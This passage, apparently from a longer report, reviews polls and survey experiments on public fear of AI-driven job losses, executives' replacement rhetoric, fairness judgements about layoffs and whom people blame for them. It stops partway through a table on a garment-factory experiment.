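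Most Americans distrusted companies' use of AI before the big forecasts of job losses, and most still do. This fits the prediction of those who blame corporate conduct better than it fits the case for restraint. Worry about jobs rose much more than distrust did, which gives some support to Amodei's view, but his view is about trust in individual executives, which none of these surveys tracked over time. The prediction that trust recovers when executives soften their tone has had little time to come true, because technology companies became more careful only in the summer of 2026. In September, YouGov still published a poll titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

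### Other causes with the same timing

Several other possible causes arrived at the same time as the talk of replacing workers, and a timing test cannot separate them.

One is the job market for young workers, which the Stanford payroll study found to be weaker in the occupations most exposed to AI. Young people looking for work can see that entry-level jobs are scarce without hearing it from executives, even if AI is only part of the reason. In a May poll, YouGov (2026) found young adults more likely than older ones to worry that AI will replace jobs they depend on, but also more likely to think that its economic gains will benefit everyone.

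Politics is another explanation. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Roser shows that a year later the figures were 49 and 56 percent, so the small national increase came from Democrats. They had seen the same announcements as Republicans, but they were also watching a president they opposed promote the industry. However, dislike of Donald Trump is unlikely to explain why Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41 to 35 percent between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop in any political group.

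Electricity has become a third source of complaint. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. Military use worries the young in particular. Members of Generation Z, whom Quinnipiac defines as people born from 1997 to 2008, opposed by 69 to 24 percent letting the armed forces use AI to select targets. These concerns could lower general goodwill towards AI, but they can hardly explain why more people expect fewer jobs. Poll questions about jobs are therefore a better place to look for any effect of executives' talk than questions about general concern.

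### The comparison across countries

American executives did most of the talking, so if their words matter, Americans ought to be unusually fearful. They are. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were mostly excited about AI products, and people in Europe and North America were more often nervous. Ipsos (2026) published regional averages in the New Zealand edition of the same survey:

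| | Excited about AI products | Nervous about AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64 | 52 |
| Latin America | 56 | 47 |
| Europe | 39 | 50 |
| North America | 29 | 65 |

North America stands out on both counts. Elsewhere, the regions differ mainly in excitement. Asians were slightly more nervous than Europeans, but many were also excited, and Ipsos notes that the same people often feel both. Europe and Asia therefore differ mainly because Asians hope for more from AI, which has little to do with talk of layoffs. People in fast-growing economies may have better memories of what new technology did for their families. Asians have also heard frightening news, since the predictions from DBS and Standard Chartered concerned jobs in Singapore, Hong Kong and India.

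New Zealanders' views of AI are hard to explain by the talk of Silicon Valley executives alone. The country has no large AI company, yet 65 percent of New Zealanders were nervous about AI products, the same as the North American average, and 58 percent expected AI to make the job market worse within three to five years. New Zealanders read American news, so the talk could have reached them. But they also share with Americans high incomes, a large office workforce and a good deal of scepticism about big companies, and any of these could have produced similar survey answers.

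International surveys show the same timing as Pew's. In 2023, Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* reported that 52 percent of people across 31 countries were nervous about AI products, and that nervousness had risen more than any other attitude in eighteen months. One in three workers expected to lose their current job to AI. In 2025, the average was again 52 percent, up two points from the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ipsos concludes that attitudes have changed little since they shifted suddenly after ChatGPT's release, although the list of countries has changed, so small differences between years mean little.

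The 2023 jump occurred in many countries at once, when American employers had barely started to announce AI layoffs, which suggests that the technology itself or news coverage of it was the cause. Between 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years. That decline is more widespread than American executives' talk would be expected to cause, though people abroad do hear that talk, and by 2026 executives in many other countries were saying similar things.

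### Hearing about AI and using it

People can come to fear for their jobs by hearing that AI replaces workers or by watching it do their work. The best evidence on how using AI affects this fear comes from *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six quarterly waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent.

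That average comes from the March 2026 wave alone, because in earlier waves the researchers put the question only to people who used generative AI at work. The average was 25 percent for users and 18 percent for non-users. A worried minority pulls both averages up, since more than half of the non-users and 40 percent of the users put their risk below 5 percent. About one user in ten thought losing their job to AI was more likely than not.

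The 20 percent figure is hard to believe as a forecast. In 2024, American workers told the New York Federal Reserve that they had a 13 percent chance of losing their job within a year for any reason. That comes to roughly 24 percent over two years, which would leave little for causes other than AI, such as bankruptcies, cost-cutting and disputes with managers. The 20 and 13 percent figures come from different surveys and years, and people are bad at estimating probabilities. The 20 percent is more useful for comparing groups than for predicting layoffs.

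In such comparisons, heavier users are more fearful. Among people who used AI at work, those who used it for ten more hours a week rated their risk 3.2 points higher, even among workers of similar age, sex, race and education in the same broad occupation. Nearly half of the less fearful users wrote with AI, compared with a third of the more fearful ones, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues think workers who draft text with AI see it as help, while programmers who watch it write working code see it doing the central part of their job.

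They then checked whether the fears had come true by comparing occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with occupations in which it can do few, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no statistically detectable effect on job advertisements or on the rate at which people became unemployed. For every ten-point increase in the share of workers they expected to use AI in an occupation, job advertisements fell by an estimated 2.7 percent, but the margin of error includes no fall at all. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than about 8 percent.

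The result on vacancies offers limited reassurance. The data on job advertisements stop in February 2025, before Amodei's interview and more than a year before employers' attributions of job cuts to AI peaked. When the researchers used a different measure of each occupation's exposure to AI, which Anthropic had built from records of actual use, advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11 percent. The researchers distrust that measure because companies under pressure to save money may be the ones that push staff to use AI. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out an effect. The data on people becoming unemployed run to late 2025 and are stronger evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs by then, but they provide little information about young people whom companies never hired.

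Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers learn to fear AI by using it. Their survey did not ask whether respondents had heard executives talk about replacing workers, so it cannot compare the effect of hearing that talk with the effect of using AI. Heavy users have probably heard more of it, because they are more likely to work at firms like Shopify that press staff to use AI and to read the technology news that carries executives' memos. That exposure could account for part of the 3.2 points.

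Using AI at work also explains rather little of people's fear. The typical user worked with AI for five hours a week, which at 3.2 points for every ten hours accounts for less than two points of perceived risk. People who never used it at work still put their risk at 18 percent on average. Some of them use a chatbot at home, but most of their fear must come from sources other than their own use of AI, such as colleagues, news reports or employers' announcements.

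Gallup's surveys of workers show the same link between use and fear, and suggest that employers can weaken it. Makridis (2026), in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, found that people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that technology would eliminate their jobs within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, before the best-known forecasts of job losses. Among workers who felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing or treated them with respect, frequent use was associated with much less fear, and this held when Makridis followed the same workers from one survey to the next. This supports critics who tell executives to change their conduct before their message. It doesn't prove that respect reduces fear, because a worker who learns that a layoff is coming may start to feel both less respected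 and more afraid.

An experiment on the effects of using AI had a different result. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), the polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 British adults of working age who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use ChatGPT for three office tasks and the rest to work without it. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to AI.

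Both predictions failed. The ChatGPT group was no more likely than the other group to expect to lose a job to AI or to a person better at using it. Its members were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it. They were also more in favour of government retraining for anyone who wants it. The researchers suggest that this support reflected sociotropic concern, since people who felt safe themselves could still see that others might not be.

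The results differed by education. Among people without a university degree, 14 percent of those who had used ChatGPT feared losing their job to someone with better technical skills, compared with 6 percent of those who had not. Among graduates, the difference was not significant. The groups were small and the result needs to be replicated, but it hints that a demonstration of AI can frighten people who doubt they can keep up with it.

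Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause than Hartley and colleagues' correlation, but it tested a much milder experience of AI. Participants used a 2023 chatbot at home for about half an hour, with no employer counting the time saved. Everyone in the comparison group already had an account, so the experiment could not show the effect of discovering AI for the first time. Its three tasks were all reading and writing, the kinds of work that the less fearful users in the American survey did with AI. Both studies can be right if people become afraid when AI does the part of the job they are paid for, or when they use it for months while their employer talks about smaller teams.

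The views of people who don't use AI are a rough guide to the effect of only hearing about it. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans what effect AI would have on society, and 47 percent expected it to be mostly or entirely negative. Among those who had seen AI in use but never used it, 62 percent did. Non-users thus have the most negative view of AI's effect on society, but in the March 2026 wave of Hartley and colleagues' survey they were less afraid for their own jobs than users were. Reports and rumours may mostly make people worry about society, while daily use may mostly make them worry about their own jobs. But non-users' low opinion of AI may also be the reason they have never tried it, since many workers who don't use it told Gallup that they prefer to work without it, object to it on ethical grounds or worry about their data (Sanders, 2026).

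## What experiments show about hearing that AI will take jobs

Unlike polls, survey experiments can isolate the effect of hearing that AI takes jobs. Political scientists and economists have run many on automation and jobs since the late 2010s. Reading about job losses usually made people a little more worried about employment in general. It hardly changed how they rated their own risk, and only sometimes changed what they wanted from the government. Almost all the interviews took place before 2025, when people had heard much less from executives about replacing workers with AI than they have now.

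### Whether a warning makes people more afraid

*Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tested whether the date in a forecast of job losses affects how people respond. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machines to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing, with a different year for each group: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no timeline. According to the UC Merced abstract, nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

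When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, people who had read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than people who had read none, but they wanted the same policies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that when each forecast was considered separately, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggested that people found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, people discount forecasts like Amodei's, as he complained.

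The results rule out a large effect of the date on fear, but the experiment was too small to rule out a small one. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) but can easily miss a smaller one. Pooling the three groups lowers that threshold to about 0.13, which may be why only the pooled comparison showed a clear effect.

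Fear may also have had little room to grow because most Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. An earlier experiment, which tested the opposite message, supports this explanation. In February and March 2019, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 who were working or looking for work in the United States and Germany. One group read that new digital technology "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because it can make firms more competitive. The text cited a published study in which hours worked had stayed the same as the use of technology grew.

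That text reduced concern about rising unemployment by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, leaving the typical reader less worried than about 56 percent of people who had not read it. Most of the change came from people who were already pessimistic about technology, and the effect was somewhat stronger in the United States. Another group read that more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones, and barely reacted. About 90 percent of respondents already expected automation to affect people unequally, so they learned nothing new from this text.

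This experiment shows that reassurance can work. But the reassurance came from academic research, and 87 percent of those who rated the texts found them trustworthy. People may have less trust in reassurance from Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips. Arntz and colleagues also warned that studies of earlier automation may not describe the effects of newer AI, so a text that gave people honest reassurance in 2019 could mislead them now.

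An experiment on 3,165 Americans, run in May 2024 and published in *Science Communication* in 2025, had much larger effects. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read an equally long article on the harm it could do in the same areas, for instance that students might no longer learn to write. A comparison group read only a short definition of AI.

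Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, whether AI would be bad or good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The article on harms lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. The article on harms also reduced support for developing AI and slightly increased support for federal regulation, by 0.21 points. The article on benefits did not reduce support for regulation.

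This is the best experimental evidence for the advocates of restraint, because the frightening article moved opinion twice as far as the hopeful one. It is weaker evidence about jobs, because the article also covered other subjects, and nobody can say how much of the 0.80 came from employment and how much from surveillance or schools. Menon and Zhang, whose study dealt only with job loss, surveyed Americans two months earlier and found much smaller changes in opinion. People had probably made up their minds about jobs sooner than about AI in classrooms or policing.

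Most texts of this kind also fail to make people more worried about their own jobs. In August and September 2022, Ladreit gave 2,977 Americans a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20 percent of its workers (*Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, 2022). One version gave no reason, while another said that the company would automate part of its production with machines and that many employees would probably become unemployed or have to take lower-paid jobs. People who read about the machines were more anxious about American jobs in general, but no more likely to think that their own occupation would be automated.

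### What readers want from the government

People who expect AI to take jobs can ask for two kinds of policy. Compensating policies, such as retraining, unemployment insurance and redistribution, support people who lose work. Restraining policies slow or limit AI, or set conditions on its use. In the dispute over executives' statements, Amodei hopes a warning will lead people to ask for preparation, while Gavin Baker and David Sacks fear it will make them want to stop building.

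Ladreit found that readers of the automation article did not support retraining and financial aid, or taxing and regulating companies, any more than the others did. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. Support for help was already high when the article gave no cause for the layoffs. About three-quarters of those readers favoured retraining, and as many favoured financial assistance.

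Ladreit's comparison is stricter than most and closer to the question of what blaming AI does. Other researchers usually compare a story about automation with no story about layoffs, so they measure the effects of the layoffs and their cause together. Both of Ladreit's groups read about the same layoffs, so the comparison isolates the effect of an employer blaming automation. Ladreit found no such effect, at least on policy views.

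Zhang had already reached a similar conclusion in three experiments of her own, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2019). Telling people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for technological change.

A warning about a person's own occupation can have more effect. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked 4,284 workers and jobseekers in the United States to estimate the chance that they would lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was 35 percent. The researchers then told some participants what workers in the same occupation had estimated in a 2020 survey. A figure of 60 percent was bad news for a driver who had guessed 10 percent and good news for one who had guessed 90.

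People who learned that the risk was higher than they had assumed wanted more redistribution. Among those who read a figure 50 to 100 points above their own estimate, the average income tax rate they preferred rose by 4 percentage points, and the basic income they thought the government should pay more than doubled (a rise of 77 log points). They also said they were more likely to join a union. They favoured government-funded retraining for adults but did not become more willing to retrain or change occupation themselves.

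The 4 points look small beside the gap an ordinary poll would show. Among people who had received no information, those who saw no risk to their jobs favoured an average tax rate below 15 percent, while those who felt certain to lose them favoured about a third, a difference of more than 18 points. Much of that difference probably reflects income, politics or temperament rather than warnings about robots. Some of it may be a real effect that the experiment missed, because people who read that the risk is 60 percent don't necessarily believe it.

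Studies disagree about which policies people favour when they fear for their own jobs. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022) that people who worried about technology supported slowing its adoption, but there was little sign that they wanted more compensation. In a more recent experiment, Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos changed views on an automation tax and on AI regulation, but not on ordinary redistribution. Both results point towards restraining the technology, while Golin and Rauh's point towards taxes and benefits. The researchers offered people different lists of policies, which may explain part of the disagreement.

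Knowledge of technology may matter as much as personal risk. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine jobs or white-collar ones. They expected readers to favour regulating AI, especially when the news concerned their own type of work. The news had a modest effect on average but a strong effect on people who knew more about technology. A programmer can judge whether a claim about automated coding is plausible, but someone who has never used AI has to accept or reject it without that knowledge. This fits the American survey in which heavier users of AI at work rated their own risk higher.

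For the largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They randomly assigned most participants to read one of three statements by invented politicians, and the rest read none. The optimistic politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The third combined both messages. The table shows the change each statement caused, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

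| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

Among people given no statement, 64 percent already wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic speech raised that share only slightly. It had a stronger effect on the reasons people gave. But the demand for action did not focus on particular measures. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, so hearing a politician discuss AI at all seems to have been enough to raise it.

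The pessimistic statement did not make people more afraid for their own jobs or more willing to sign a petition. The statements mostly changed the views of people who had believed the opposite, as the reassuring text had in the 2019 experiment in Germany and the United States. Optimists who read the pessimistic speech became more likely to mention job losses, and pessimists who read the optimistic one became less likely to want intervention. Battiston and colleagues concluded that talk about AI and jobs brings people's views closer together, unlike talk about most political subjects.

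Reducing people's worry doesn't necessarily change their politics either. In the 2019 experiment, the pessimists whose fears about unemployment eased did not change what they wanted from the government, while people who were already optimistic about technology wanted less intervention after reading the same text.

### Why fairness may matter more than fear

Many experiments raise worry without raising demand for policy, perhaps because fearing something doesn't by itself give anyone a duty to prevent it. A farmer who fears a drought may buy insurance but has nobody to be angry with, while a worker who thinks an employer has taken something unfairly can demand it back.

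An experiment that Jeffrey published in 2021, with about 2,500 UK residents, provides the most direct support. Telling people that workers were vulnerable to automation did not raise their support for redistribution, but rhetoric that presented the outcome as unfair did. Golin and Rauh cite it as evidence that a sense of unfairness can turn concern about automation into a demand for redistribution, as do Arntz and colleagues. According to Ladreit's summary, a follow-up by Jeffrey and Matakos found that learning how automation could affect inequality did little to change views on redistribution in general, but appeared to change them among people who had recently suffered a setback at work.

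Ladreit's results help explain why stories about automation so often have little effect on readers. Participants did not regard automation as particularly unfair to workers. Those who read that machines had caused the layoffs were more likely to think the company was justified than those given no reason. This gives employers an incentive for AI washing beyond investors' reactions, because citing AI may make the same layoffs look more legitimate to the public. However, her 2022 survey used an article about layoffs at a food factory, and office workers may judge a bank that replaces staff with a chatbot more harshly.

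Judgements of fairness are also easy to change. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues ran an experiment in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Their latest price examples date from 2023, so this evidence also predates the loudest forecasts. Some participants read a news story that gave only the drawbacks of a manufacturer's decision to automate. Others also read, in general terms, that automation has benefits. A third group saw tables with exact prices, wages and job numbers before and after the change. The product's price fell by 50 percent, 20 percent or not at all, and the firm sometimes hired more data specialists, but factory workers were always worse off.

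The 7,655 people who rated the decision gave it an average fairness score of 3.23 when they knew only the costs. General information about benefits raised the score by 0.45, and the exact figures raised it by only 0.14. People who are told only that benefits exist may imagine larger gains than the figures show. The general information also made people more willing to say they would make the same decision if they were chief executive, but the exact figures did not.

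The same experiment fits poorly with the theory that fairness drives politics. Readers came to see the decision as fairer, but their support for social spending, a basic income, job guarantees, retraining and a tax on companies that replace workers did not change detectably. The effect may run mainly in one direction, with a sense of injustice creating demands that a sense of fairness doesn't remove. People may also support retraining whatever they think of the company, since average support for it was above 4 on a five-point scale in every group. Jeffrey's result is some evidence that fairness matters, but it needs more support.

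An invented layoff shows how fear and unfairness can vary independently. An insurer with 2,000 claims clerks installs software that lets 1,600 do the work. In each version, it dismisses the other 400 on the same severance terms and saves £20 million a year.

In the version that stresses necessity, the chief executive explains that a rival with the same software has cut its premiums by a tenth. The insurer has lost money for two years, and the directors have given up their bonuses. The savings will pay for lower premiums, and without them the other 1,600 jobs would be at risk.

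In the version that stresses profit, the insurer has just reported a record year. The £20 million will go to shareholders, and the chief executive will receive a bonus for reaching the savings target.

Suppose Ruth, the claims processor from the earlier example, works for a competitor and reads one of these announcements. The necessity version should frighten her more, because if one insurer must automate to survive, hers probably must too, whereas her employer could choose not to automate for profit. But the profit version gives her more reason to be angry, because the company could have kept the clerks or shared the gains. A quarter of one year's savings would pay for £12,500 of retraining for each person dismissed.

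Ruth should want more from the government after reading about necessity if fear is what matters politically, and after reading about profit if unfairness matters more. The profit announcement may also lead her to want something different, such as a tax on the insurer or a rule that companies must share what they save, rather than taxpayer help for unlucky workers. It would probably also damage her trust in businesses more. Neither announcement gives her any reason to doubt that the software works.

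Two older surveys in the United States and Canada suggest that people are more forgiving about profit than this example assumes. Respondents judged layoffs fairer when demand had fallen than when the employees' own suggestions had made the jobs unnecessary. They also accepted new technology as a justification. Layoffs seemed fairer to them when the chief executive voluntarily shared the pain, and only slightly less fair when the chief executive received a bonus for carrying them out. But the surveys predate the dispute over AI, and people forgive a hypothetical bonus more easily than one paid at a firm that has just dismissed their friend.

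The finding about employees' suggestions fits a real case at Standard Chartered. Bill Winters praised staff for helping to get the new computer system right when those same staff were about to lose their jobs. By the earlier respondents' standards, their help made the loss less fair, because the bank was repaying effort with dismissal. Employees asked to teach AI tools how they do their work could object on the same grounds.

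Real announcements tend to cite both necessity and profit, because staff and investors read the same statements. The profit message may undo the effect of the necessity message, but no experiment seems to have tested what people conclude when they hear both.

### From a survey text to a real chief executive

People in an experiment's comparison group have already heard plenty about AI, so the experiment measures only what one more text adds. By March 2024 Americans had seen more than a year of news about ChatGPT and jobs, so the small effects that Menon and Zhang found don't show that years of such talk have had little effect. Most people may have already absorbed the message, or they may take less notice of a forecast after hearing it many times.

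People also pay more attention to texts in experiments than to most real statements. Battiston and colleagues required participants to correctly answer questions about the speech they had read before continuing. The *Science Communication* researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. Few people who saw the phrase "lower-value human capital" on their phones in May 2026 read Winters's remarks that closely. An experiment may therefore exaggerate the effect of a single headline but understate the effect of seeing similar headlines every week.

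Findings differ on how long the effects last. About two months after the experiment with political speeches, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found that the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. In the meantime, Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen. In the 2019 experiment on scientific information, however, a follow-up survey found that the change in people's views had lasted. Battiston and colleagues suggest that the effect of a text fades faster if it only draws attention to a subject than if it teaches the reader a fact.

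Executives' statements include both slogans and facts. Jack Dorsey's claim that AI has changed what it means to run a company is mostly a slogan. Standard Chartered's plan to shrink its support functions is a fact about the bank's intentions, and its employees are unlikely to forget it in two months. For the public, the plan may be little more than another reminder that AI takes jobs. But news organisations publish such reminders constantly, so worry could stay high even if the effect of each one is brief.

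In these experiments, the message usually comes from an expert, a journalist or no particular source. Golin and Rauh told some workers that their job-loss figure came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in similar jobs. The figure attributed to fellow workers had slightly more influence on views about redistribution. In a survey of 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered a message about AI and the environment.

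Unlike all of these speakers, a chief executive who says that clerks will lose their jobs may be announcing a decision, not just making a forecast as an economist would. Listeners have to judge both whether the employer is telling the truth and whether the employer is behaving well. A message from a known boss may therefore have effects that one from an anonymous expert could not, so separate evidence is needed on how people react to particular employers and brands.

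Researchers seem not to have published any experiment that randomly assigned people to read what Amodei, Jassy, Winters or any other executive said about job losses. In the closest test, Engagious (2026) tried out scripts on focus groups in August 2026 to find ways of building support for AI regulation. The first script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei on catastrophic risks rather than job losses, and listeners treated these risks as conjecture. The second-round script instead described a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most listeners had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the account had a "sizable persuasive effect".

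That result suggests a real event persuades people better than a famous executive's prediction. This would fit Gallup's figures, in which workers' fears for their own jobs rose only after large companies had announced cuts. However, focus groups are small, Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and the rounds differed in more than the names. People may also react differently to a warning about science-fiction disasters than to one about their own pay.

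A proper test could have one group read a passage from Jassy's memo and another read Etsy's denial that AI drove its cuts. Other groups could read the same words attributed to an unnamed expert, which would show how much the speaker's identity matters. All the participants could answer the same questions again a month later, to check whether any effect lasts.

The existing experiments also provide much more evidence about fear and policy than about trust. The *Science Communication* researchers asked about trust in science, which fell by 0.22 points on the seven-point scale after the article on harms. Golin and Rauh found that workers who received good news about their jobs reported higher trust in politicians. Neither result shows whether customers or staff lose confidence in a company that predicts job losses. Huang and Amodei disagree most directly on this question, which the experiments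 have hardly tested.

Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found suggestive, though not experimental, evidence in the reviews that employees post about their employers. Workers who mentioned AI complained about poor training, weak leadership and doubtful productivity gains, but their comments on job security were by far the most critical. People who post reviews have often already fallen out with their employer, so the researchers cannot tell from the complaints alone whether AI caused the bad feeling or gave unhappy workers something else to complain about.

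Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people will do. Battiston and colleagues offered participants real petitions on Change.org. About 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent of the sample did. The balanced petition drew 52 percent of the actual signatures, and the pessimistic one drew 36 percent. Golin and Rauh's finding about unions has the same weakness, since people can tell a researcher they might join a union without paying dues or risking their manager's goodwill.

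Managers may be an exception to the pattern of weak responses. In an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, those who watched a video about AI's potential to displace workers became less willing to adopt or recommend AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. That is about three times the effect that scientific reassurance had on workers' fears in 2019. They also planned to employ somewhat fewer people. A video about AI's benefits for productivity had no significant effect on average. These results also measure intentions rather than actions, but middle managers decide how their teams work, and when executives talk about replacing staff, the managers who would have to carry it out hear it too.

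## Whom people blame when machines replace workers

When a machine takes over someone's work, people can blame the employer who bought it, AI and the companies that make it, outsiders such as immigrants and foreign competitors, or nobody. Whom they blame affects what they do next. Someone who blames the employer may join a union or shop elsewhere, someone who blames AI companies may want limits on AI, and someone who blames foreigners may vote for tariffs. People who blame nobody may do nothing. Those who urge restraint in talk of replacing workers, such as Jensen Huang, assume that such talk turns people against AI and its makers. Most research on blame predates that talk and concerns robots and factories.

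### Automation compared with offshoring

Consumers react more negatively to mass layoffs when a company moves the jobs abroad than when it cuts them for other reasons, including automation. Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues (2025) report this finding in *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring*. They ran nine experiments with 5,568 participants and analysed 29,045 consumer responses to layoffs in an online community and 1,261 layoff announcements in the European Union.

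Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at the Wharton School and one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the difference comes from a broken "social contract", the unspoken expectation that firms will support the communities they operate in. In his account, any mass layoff breaks this contract, but moving the jobs abroad breaks it more flagrantly. The experiments support this explanation, because offshoring did more damage when the workers lived in the consumers' own country, when the firm was domestic and when most of its customers were domestic too. A general dislike of cost-cutting would not explain this pattern.

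Automation draws a milder reaction than offshoring, though the firm still breaks the contract. This difference gives companies a reason for AI washing. Forrester expects many of the jobs that employers cut in the name of AI to return offshore, and a company that mentions only AI avoids the harsher reaction unless its customers find out where the work went.

### What layoffs cost a brand

Marketing researchers Vardit Landsman and Stefan Stremersch studied sales after 205 layoff announcements that 20 car brands made in nine countries between 2000 and 2015, as Weingarden (2020) reported in *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs*. In the year after an announcement, the brand's sales in that country were 8.7 percent below what their model predicted without the announcement. Sales fell after two-thirds of the announcements. Customers also responded less to the brand's advertising and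 became 19.2 percent more sensitive to its prices, according to IESE Business School's *Yes, layoffs are bad for your brand* (2020).

The 8.7 percent figure depends on how well the model accounts for other causes, since carmakers often cut staff when sales are already weak. Some customers may also leave because they sympathise with the workers and blame the firm, while others may blame no one but see the cuts as a sign that quality will fall or that the firm may not last.

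A company's image may recover faster than its sales. Samuel Stäbler and colleagues found that brand strength, a measure of a brand's standing with consumers, fell an average of 18 percent after a layoff announcement and recovered after about seven weeks. According to *The effects of mass layoffs on a brand* (Wolf, 2023), advertising and social media activity made the damage worse because consumers thought them expensive and less trustworthy. News about the company and its social responsibility work reduced the damage, as did a good prior reputation.

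Published summaries of these two studies don't compare layoffs due to automation with other layoffs. They show that customers react to job cuts, but not whether a company can soften the reaction by citing AI as the reason for the cuts. Car buyers can also switch brands more easily than a firm that borrows from Standard Chartered can switch banks.

### Losing one's own job to a machine

People judge replacement by a machine differently when the job is their own. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes experiments by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni. Some participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Most preferred that the firm hire people. Other participants imagined that they were the employee about to lose the job, and most preferred to be replaced by a robot.

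The researchers attributed the reversal to two feelings. Losing a job to another person threatens self-worth more, because it invites comparison with the replacement. Losing it to a robot causes more worry about future income, because the worker's skills may become obsolete. When people imagine losing their own job, the threat to self-worth outweighs the worry about money. Big Think described a survey of 296 manufacturing workers, a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon. The workers surveyed also preferred being replaced by robots to being replaced by people.

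These results seem to conflict with the offshoring research, in which observers preferred machines to foreign workers. The social contract may explain the difference, because the community keeps the job when a firm replaces one local worker with another, while offshoring sends the job and its wages abroad.

The results also suggest why Bill Winters's phrase "lower-value human capital" hurt. Workers who lose their jobs to software can usually avoid thinking that someone better has replaced them, but the phrase seemed to rank the staff anyway. Fuchs told the Technical University of Munich (2019) that employee representatives might react less strongly to automation than to outsourcing. Unite's attack on Barclays gives reason to doubt that this holds for AI.

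AI may threaten people more than the robots of 2019 did. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* summarised five experiments with 850 participants, in which replacement by AI or robots threatened people's sense of control, while replacement by another person threatened their sense of belonging. To compensate, participants replaced by AI more often chose products with large logos (41.8 percent against 23.9 percent), and those replaced by a person gave more to charity ($10.30 against $7.19). Neither reaction involves confronting an employer, but the experiments offered participants purchases and donations, not protests.

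### Misplaced blame

Misplaced blame means holding immigrants, foreign trade or another party responsible for job losses that machines caused. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) provides some of the clearest evidence of it. The study analysed 5,685 responses from Americans surveyed in the summer of 2018 through an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read a news article about a garment factory. In the comparison group's version, the factory announced its plans for the year. In the other versions, it was about to close, putting 900 jobs at risk, and a spokesman gave one of several reasons for the closure.

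Everyone then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give the workers financial help, or restrict clothing imports. The table shows the percentage who chose import restrictions, adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Reason for the closure | Chose import restrictions | Change from comparison group |
|---|---|---|
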